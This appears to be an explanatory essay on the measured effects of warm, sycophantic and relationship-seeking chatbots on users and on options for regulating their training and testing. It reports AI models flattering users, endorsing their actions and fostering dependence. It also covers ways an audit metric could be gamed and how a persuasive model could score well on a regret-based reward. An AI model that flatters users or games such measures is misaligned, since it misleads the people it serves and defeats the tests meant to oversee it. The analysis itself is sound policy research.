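The odds ratio was 1.70 for people who had personal conversations with a warm model compared with people who debated policy with a cold one, or one additional case in 11 people. By the same calculation, the interval for this odds ratio is about 1.18 to 2.44. Assuming a baseline of 18%, which fits the reported figures, the interval corresponds to between one additional case in 38 people and one in 6.

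Personal topics alone had an odds ratio of 1.27, which again meant one additional case in 23. Warmth and personal topics each added about 4.3 percentage points, which together make up nearly all of the combined effect of 9 points. If that is right, making the model colder would remove about half of the additional cases and leave the half associated with personal conversations.

### Why real training may have smaller effects

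Most of the experiments compared versions that differed much more than two releases of one product would. In *PRISM-X*, preference training raised relationship-seeking by 0.63 points on a ten-point scale. In the steering-vector study, one unit of steering raised it by 2.39 points on a similar scale. The warm and cold versions in that study differed by 1.5 units on average, or about 3.6 points, so the effect of preference training was roughly a sixth as large.

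The fraction is rough because the two studies used different graders and messages. The effects on people also may not shrink in proportion. Attachment rose until a strength of about +0.5 and then fell, so a small step below that peak could cause more than a sixth of the harm. Small steps can also add up. Across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year. At that pace, models would take nearly four years to cover the distance between the cold and warm versions.

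The participants in the live chats rated their own conduct immediately after hearing a verdict on it, and we don't know how fast that effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. If feelings about a quarrel faded at the same rate, the effect of 0.63 would fall to about 0.25 after a month.

Prompts can exaggerate the effect of training, because they can impose the same behaviour on every conversation, but they aren't always the stronger method. In the steering-vector study, when other models were prompted for matching levels of warmth, each step up raised relationship-seeking by only 0.78 points in GPT-4o and 1.83 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A prompted experiment could therefore also understate the effect of training, if the prompt changes the model less than training would.

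### Why real use may have larger effects

Some effects grow over time. In the steering-vector trial, after one week, people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI 7.2 points more than people who debated policy. After four weeks, the gap was 10.1 points. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts more than doubled, from 4.2 points to 9.3. These are effects of the topic, not of warmth, but they show that a one-week trial could miss much of the effect of a month of conversation. The longest of these experiments lasted four weeks, so nobody knows whether the gaps would keep growing over a year.

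The participants were also selected and fairly well protected. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues accepted only people with a suitable conflict to discuss, and chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. In the steering-vector trial, the researchers excluded people who failed attention or engagement checks, gave participants a button for reporting harm, and sent them educational material every week. These sensible precautions make serious harm less likely than it would be for someone using a chatbot alone.

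Harm may also fall mainly on a few vulnerable users, which is hard to see in an average. In the steering-vector trial, the 95% interval for emotional health includes an average decline of up to 0.05 standard deviations. An average decline of that size could result from a decline of 0.5 standard deviations among 10% of users, or 1 standard deviation among 5%. If only 1% were affected, their decline could be as large as 5 standard deviations, far more than almost any real change in health, so the average can't rule out severe harm to 1 user in 100. Larger effects could also be missed if the same model helped some people and hurt others.

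Cheng and colleagues checked whether personality, demographics and attitudes to AI changed the effect of approval. They found little sign that they did, although in one scenario study approval had a stronger effect on people with positive attitudes to AI. They conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. The results show that the average effect wasn't confined to an obvious group, but the study was too small to establish that everyone reacts alike.

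If a trait split the 800 people in the live chats into equal halves, the standard error of the difference between the halves' effects would be about 0.23 points. The difference would have to be about 0.64 points, well over half of the average effect, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study could therefore easily have missed a group that was one and a half times as susceptible as everyone else. Personality questionnaires are also no substitute for recruiting people with psychosis, severe depression or a recent bereavement.

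A trial that recruited only vulnerable people could detect an effect of 0.5 with about 63 per group. If 5% of the population were vulnerable, a general trial would need about 1,260 people per group to include that many, so recruiting vulnerable people directly would allow a much smaller trial. But it would require medical supervision, and researchers could hardly justify assigning people in crisis to a model they expected to harm them. They could instead test whether a change intended to make an ordinary assistant safer helps these people.

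### Multiplying by the number of users

A small average change can move many people across a threshold. Suppose 10% of a product's users score above the cutoff on a depression questionnaire, and scores follow a bell curve. If an update raised everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations, the share above the cutoff would rise to about 10.9%, or about 9,000 more people per million users. The steering-vector trial's interval includes both this effect and an improvement of the same size, which would leave about 8,500 fewer people per million above the cutoff.

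A common shortcut is to multiply a trial's result by a product's number of users. For a chatbot with 10 million users, one additional case of the "dependency" pattern per 23 people would mean about 435,000 additional cases. That figure assumes that all 10 million use the chatbot as the participants did and the company switches them from a cold version to a warm one.

Before the trial, 4% of participants used AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. If the same share of the product's users did so, and only they were affected, the estimate would fall to about 17,000 cases. If the update were also only a sixth as large as the difference between the cold and warm versions, and the effect shrank in proportion, the estimate would be about 3,000. Because the interval for the odds ratio starts at about 1.00, the true number could be close to zero.

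These adjustments could also be too large. Daily users may be lonelier than the average participant and react more strongly, and occasional users may be affected a little. An update that reaches everyone could have effects that no trial of separate individuals can detect, for example if a group of friends all start asking the same agreeable chatbot about their quarrels.

### Compared with leaving Facebook

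An experiment on social media gives a sense of scale. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their self-reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with users who kept theirs active.

That effect is small, but it is nearly twice the largest average effect on emotional health, positive or negative, within the steering-vector trial's interval. On this evidence, making a chatbot warm instead of cold affects the average person's emotional health less than leaving Facebook does.

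However, the Facebook experiment measured the effect of giving up a whole product, which had taken up about an hour of users' day. Everyone in the steering-vector trial used a chatbot, for only 5 to 10 minutes each weekday, so that trial measured the effect of one design choice. The equivalent of the Facebook experiment for chatbots would pay regular users to stop for a month and compare them with users who carried on.

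## Do the effects justify regulating post-training?

A government that wants to protect chatbot users can regulate how companies train models or what the models write, or it can require companies to test their models and disclose what they find. The evidence best supports rules on testing and disclosure. Training can change a model's manner without anyone intending or announcing it, but no trial has shown that a warmer or more agreeable model worsens the average user's health.

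A rule could do five different things:

- restrict a training signal, for example by forbidding companies to reward a model for thumbs-up clicks
- forbid a trait that training can produce, such as excessive flattery or claims to have feelings
- require tests before release, either of the model's responses or of its effect on people
- require companies to announce changes and give outside researchers access
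- hold companies responsible for harm to users, whatever method produced it

### What existing law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that responds in an adaptive, human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but a general assistant that remembers its users could qualify. Operators have to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they need a protocol for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they also have to remind the user every three hours to take a break.

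SB 243 contains nothing about training or flattery. A California Assembly committee analysis, apparently of an earlier version of the bill, named sycophancy as a chief concern. The analysis also described a duty to take reasonable steps against manipulative ways of maximising engagement, which the enacted text does not include.

California's next law does cover flattery. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). A summary of the law in National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists conduct that operators have to take reasonable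 measures to prevent when the user is a child. It includes:

- praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- simulated romantic interest
- claims to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- discouraging the child from taking breaks

This list closely resembles researchers' definitions of sycophancy and relationship-seeking. The law also requires operators to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to have independent audits every two years after the first. Existing chatbots need their first audit by 2029. The law replaces the rules for minors in SB 243, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. A company can comply by retraining the model, rewriting its system prompt or filtering its responses, because the law regulates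 what reaches the child.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists SB 243 and New York's S-3008C among the first laws on companion chatbots. The New York law requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader ban. Article 5 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It is unclear whether a model that learned to flatter as a side effect of training uses such a technique, and the average effects in the trials would probably not count as significant harm. A separate part of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, including what they designed the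 model to optimise for. They have to show this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but the public doesn't get to see it.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interaction services in December 2025. The rules would forbid providers from designing services to replace social contact or make users emotionally dependent. This could limit what providers reward in training.

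US officials have also used older laws to put pressure on companies. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Three months later, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies and brands (signatory count from Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They warned that flattering or misleading responses might already violate laws on defective products, failure to warn and unfair business practices (Attorneys General, 2025).

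Their letter is unusually specific about post-training. In it, they blame RLHF, and thumbs-up data in particular, for making models sycophantic. Two of their 16 demands are that companies train their raters to recognise sycophancy, and that companies publish the changes they make to training data and fine-tuning when they find it. They also ask for tests before release, recalls of models that companies can't fix, and the separation of revenue decisions from safety decisions. None of these demands is binding, and none would prohibit companies from using thumbs-up data.

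| Law or official action | Training | Responses | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers must document it | Bans harmful manipulation | To regulators |
| California SB 243 | Not covered | Suicide and self-harm; sexual material for minors | AI notices, annual reports |
| California SB 1119 | Indirectly, through risk assessments | Flattery, claimed emotion and other conduct towards children | Safety policies, audit summaries |
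| New York S-3008C | Not covered | Suicide and self-harm | AI notices |
| China's draft rules | Dependence may not be a design goal | Bans emotional manipulation | AI notices |
| Attorneys general's letter | Asks for instruction of raters | Asks for tests and recalls | Asks for warnings and details of training changes |
| FTC inquiry | Not its main subject | Asks how companies test for harm | Companies answer to the FTC |

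### Why competition may not be enough

Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to correct sycophancy. People in their experiments rated approving responses as better and were more willing to return for advice after receiving them. A company that made its model franker might therefore lose customers to one that didn't. The researchers want regulators to recognise sycophancy as a distinct category of harm, and suggest requiring companies to audit a model's behaviour before release.

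Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a standard example, and personal advice often qualifies too. The café owner knows whether he enjoyed the chatbot's answer, but he can't know how his life would have gone if the answer had been franker. He also can't compare training practices, because companies seldom publish their reward signals.

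Competition does discourage flattery that people notice. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days, and readers in the study by Rehani and colleagues trusted obsequious chatbots less. But this pressure may only make flattery subtler. A model that approves of everything in a measured, thoughtful tone could keep the users who want approval without annoying those who dislike gushing.

Some of the harm also falls on people who never chose to use the chatbot. If it persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, she is worse off too. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that companies optimise for individual users' satisfaction, while the effects on other people remain mostly invisible. Protecting those people is a better answer to the charge of paternalism than protecting users, because it applies even when the user is content. The evidence that they are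 harmed is still thin, because Cheng and colleagues measured only how willing people were to make amends.

In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier blames the companies more directly, writing that nothing about generative AI makes chatbots sycophantic, so their flattery is a design decision made for profit. He fears that governments will repeat their failure to regulate social media. His account of the cause is too simple. Some base models already give in to users, and OLMo 3 became more sycophantic after training on preference data that mostly favoured correction. But companies do decide whether to test for sycophancy and whether to release a sycophantic model, and they can be held responsible for those decisions even if they never wanted the trait.

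The case for regulation is different for children, because they can't be expected to look after their own interests as adults do. In surveys cited by Cheng and colleagues, nearly a third of American teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person. But the trials of warmth and flattery enrolled adults, so Adam's Law rests mainly on reported tragedies and the general case for protecting children. The attorneys general list several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. These cases are a good reason for caution, but they can't show how common the harm is or whether a training choice caused it.

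### Objections and replies

The main objection to broad regulation is that, in the trials, a month with a warm model left average emotional and social health almost unchanged. Defenders of regulation can reply that an average may hide severe harm to a few people, and that a month is short. They can also question whether agreeable advice benefits users. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve. A rule that made advice less agreeable might therefore reduce users' enjoyment without depriving them of any lasting benefit. Neither reply establishes that the harm is large enough to justify a ban.

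Industry groups objected more to the burden of compliance than to the evidence. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) called SB 1119 an "important step in the right direction" but led a coalition that opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. According to a California Assembly analysis, the coalition found the duties too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a trade association, objected to the overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that start-ups would bear disproportionate costs. The enacted law partly addresses the concerns about overlap and cost by replacing the older rules for minors and exempting operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audit requirements until 2032. That exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, which are the products most deliberately designed for attachment.

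Another objection is that companies could easily avoid a rule on training by using a system prompt to produce the same conduct, such as flattery. Cheng and colleagues needed only an instruction to make GPT-4o treat users' actions as justified. The obvious solution is to regulate the chatbot as people use it, including its prompt and memory.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that prompts and product design are enough to fix the problem and companies can leave training alone. Anderson and colleagues reply that such fixes will have to keep counteracting what the model has learned. In April 2025, OpenAI first limited the damage with a new system prompt, then replaced the model.

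#### Can companies game the tests?

Companies could learn to pass a required test without giving better advice. For example, Cheng and colleagues propose auditing models by their action endorsement rate, which is the share of approvals among answers that openly approve or disapprove of the user. In their data, models openly approved in about 25 of every 100 answers and openly disapproved in 3, a rate of 25/28, or 89%. The rate for people was 39%. A company could lower its model's rate to 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, by making 23 of the approving answers noncommittal. The model would then nearly match the human rate, but it would still disapprove in only 3 of every 100 answers, compared with 19 for people.

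Their test with Reddit posts has a similar weakness, because a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score. Auditors could add posts in which the forum cleared the poster, keep the test questions secret, replace them regularly and use several measures. Counting implied approval would close the loophole in the endorsement rate, but human annotators often disagreed about which answers implied it.

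Gaming is harder to prevent when nobody agrees on what the test should measure. Batzner and colleagues note that even the line between sycophancy and personalisation is unclear. Some personalisation is desirable, such as explaining fractions differently to a nine-year-old and an accountant. The attorneys general use even broader terms. Their definition of "delusional" covers responses that are false, likely to mislead or human-like, which would include ordinary factual mistakes and perhaps polite phrases such as "I'm happy to help".

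#### Warmth, speech and paternalism

Warmth also has value. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary (2026) acknowledged that companion chatbots can offer support and comfort, while considering a bill to restrict them. In the steering-vector trial, people were in a slightly better mood after talking to a warm model. A rule could restrict only undeserved approval and still allow warmth. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that approval is the better target, because a neutral tone didn't weaken its effect on people's judgement. Separating the two in training may be difficult, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth alone made models less accurate.

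Rules on what a chatbot may say also raise questions of free expression. According to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*, critics called California's package of online safety laws a "First Amendment nightmare". American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's responses are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected at an early stage of a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide. If courts do protect them, a ban on disproportionate praise would be hard to defend because it depends on the content of the responses. Courts usually apply a less demanding test to a duty to report facts about a product.

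The charge of paternalism applies mainly to rules for adults. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, just over half of the people who tried three versions of a model chose to keep the sycophantic one. A government would need a strong reason to take that choice away. But those people had tried all three versions, while users of commercial chatbots usually get whatever manner the company chose. Telling users about the company's choice and offering them alternatives would respect their preferences more than a ban or the present situation.

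### Which rules does the evidence support?

To justify a ban on training with thumbs-up data, a government would need evidence that models trained without it behave better toward people. No company has published such a comparison, and OpenAI changed several things at once in its 2025 update, so the effect of thumbs-up data can't be isolated there.

The evidence doesn't support a ban on training with user clicks. A ban might not prevent sycophancy, since OLMo 3 became more sycophantic without any user clicks. Companies would also lose information about real failures, such as advice that users come to regret, and they might replace it with a worse signal that outsiders understand even less.

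**Forbidding traits.** Banning a trait requires evidence of harm and a definition that companies, auditors and judges will apply in the same way. The items in Adam's Law differ greatly in how consistently they can be applied. Anyone who reads a transcript can usually tell whether a chatbot claimed to be human or expressed romantic interest in a child, but whether it praised a child's poem too much is a matter of taste.

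The penalties make this vagueness costly. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently failed to take reasonable measures against flattery could owe up to $50 million if 10,000 children were affected. A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot praise children less, even when they have earned it. The duty to take *reasonable* measures reduces this risk, since a company wouldn't be liable for every excessive compliment.

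Clear bans on models deceiving children or engaging them in romance don't need to wait for a trial, because people have good reasons to object to both practices whatever their average effect on health. A general ban on flattery or warmth for adults would need much stronger evidence. The experiments haven't established how much flattery is harmful, and in the steering-vector trial some effects peaked at moderate warmth, so a simple upper limit could be set in the wrong place.

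**Requiring tests before release.** Automated tests of a model's responses are cheap enough to run on every update, and they can detect large changes. They would probably have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's 2025 update, since the company's launch tests didn't measure sycophancy. The case for requiring such tests is strong as long as a bad score leads to further investigation instead of an automatic ban.

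Trials on people are harder to require, because detecting small effects takes thousands of participants and changes in attachment can take weeks to appear. GPT-4o received five major updates in about a year, so a four-week trial of each would have taken 20 weeks in total. A more workable rule would require a trial only when automated tests show a large change in a trait such as sycophancy or relationship-seeking. The company could run the trial as part of a randomised gradual release. Nobody knows yet how much a graded trait has to change before it matters to users, so the first threshold would be partly a guess.

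Adam's Law requires operators to test their products on children and parents every two years, but only to check that people can find, understand and use the safety features and controls. Operators don't have to measure how the chatbot's manner affects a child. The risk assessment comes closer to covering that effect, but it depends on what counts as a substantial modification. OpenAI thought users would find its 2025 update subtle. A definition based on measured changes in the model's responses would be more reliable than one based on what the company thinks it has changed.

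**Rules requiring notice and access** need the least evidence of harm, because part of their purpose is to produce that evidence. Companies change their products without saying exactly what they changed, and outsiders can mistake one version for another. A public record of version dates and of changes to system prompts and reward signals would help. The attorneys general also want independent researchers to be able to test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval.

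Access carries risks because conversations contain private information and a detailed training recipe is valuable to competitors. Companies could give approved researchers access on secure systems and publish only summaries. Telling users in the middle of a trial that they had the new, less flattering version would affect the results, so a company could publish a version number immediately and the full description when the trial ends.

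Notices are a less promising way to protect users. SB 243 and New York's law rely heavily on reminders that the chatbot is an AI, and the attorneys general ask for a permanent on-screen warning. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, knowing that a response came from an AI did little to protect people from its influence. Repeated reminders might still help in other ways, such as by interrupting a long conversation, but the experiment didn't test this.

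**Holding companies responsible for outcomes.** A duty to avoid harm covers training, prompts, memory and any method companies invent later. Existing product liability and consumer protection laws may already impose this duty, as the attorneys general argue. SB 243 lets people sue if a violation of its rules injures them, and Adam's Law lets children who suffer actual harm sue over violations of some of its duties.

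It is hard to prove what caused the harm in a particular case. In the steering-vector trial, an estimated 25.4% of people with a warm model showed the "dependency" pattern, compared with 21% of those with a cold one. If warmth prevented no cases, it caused about 17% of the cases among users of the warm model (4.4 of every 25.4). Someone with that pattern who sued the company couldn't use these figures to show that warmth was more likely than not the cause, because warmth would have to at least double the risk. A transcript in which a chatbot encouraged a specific dangerous act would be far better evidence.

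Private lawsuits are therefore best suited to severe harm that someone can trace to a conversation. A regulator can deal with small increases in risk across many users, because it can rely on the difference between groups without identifying the people affected. It would need the company's data to do so, which is another reason to require access.

### Training for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and evaluates for users' long-term well-being. Companies could adopt this proposal without a new law. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement by referring to the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could always overrule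 it.

The hard part is finding a training signal. Suppose someone asks week after week whether a romantic interest who rarely writes back is just busy. Each reassuring answer might get a thumbs-up, although together they delay an honest look at the situation. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to reward better advice:

- Score each response for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as considering another person's perspective. This is the cheapest method, but someone has to check that the scores predict real outcomes.
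- Train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions to reward responses along the way.
- Follow people up and train the assistant to favour whole conversations that ended in less regret or more clarity. This is the most direct method and the most expensive.

The second method can use a technique called potential-based shaping. Let V be the predicted outcome at a given point, from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, the extra reward for each response is

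V after the response − V before the response

Suppose V starts at 0.50, falls to 0.40 after an empty reassurance, and rises to 0.65 after a useful question. The two responses earn −0.10 and +0.25, so the model gets feedback long before anyone knows the result. If the person later reports a good outcome, worth 1, the program adds that reward and resets V to zero, for a net reward of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The three rewards add up to 0.50, which is the outcome's value of 1 minus the starting prediction of 0.50. Since the model can't change the starting prediction, the extra rewards don't alter which final outcome earns the most reward.

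The method helps identify which responses led to a good result, but people still have to define what counts as good. If the measure is regret reported a month later, a persuasive model could score well by convincing people that they had chosen wisely. The measure would also be biased if people whose lives had gone badly were less likely to reply.

Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy concerns, and propose collecting as little data as possible, only from people who agree to it. They also concede that an opt-in mode can still be paternalistic, because labels and defaults influence what people choose. They would therefore audit the labels and defaults too, and have providers disclose what each mode is optimised for and repeat the same tests after every major update.

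No experiment has compared such a mode with an ordinary assistant. A voluntary mode also doesn't remove the commercial incentive to please, and the people most drawn to constant approval may be the least likely to select a coach. Still, the proposal would give adults a choice they rarely have now. A company could test it by offering the mode to a random selection of users and, some months later, asking everyone, including those who declined it, how they were doing.
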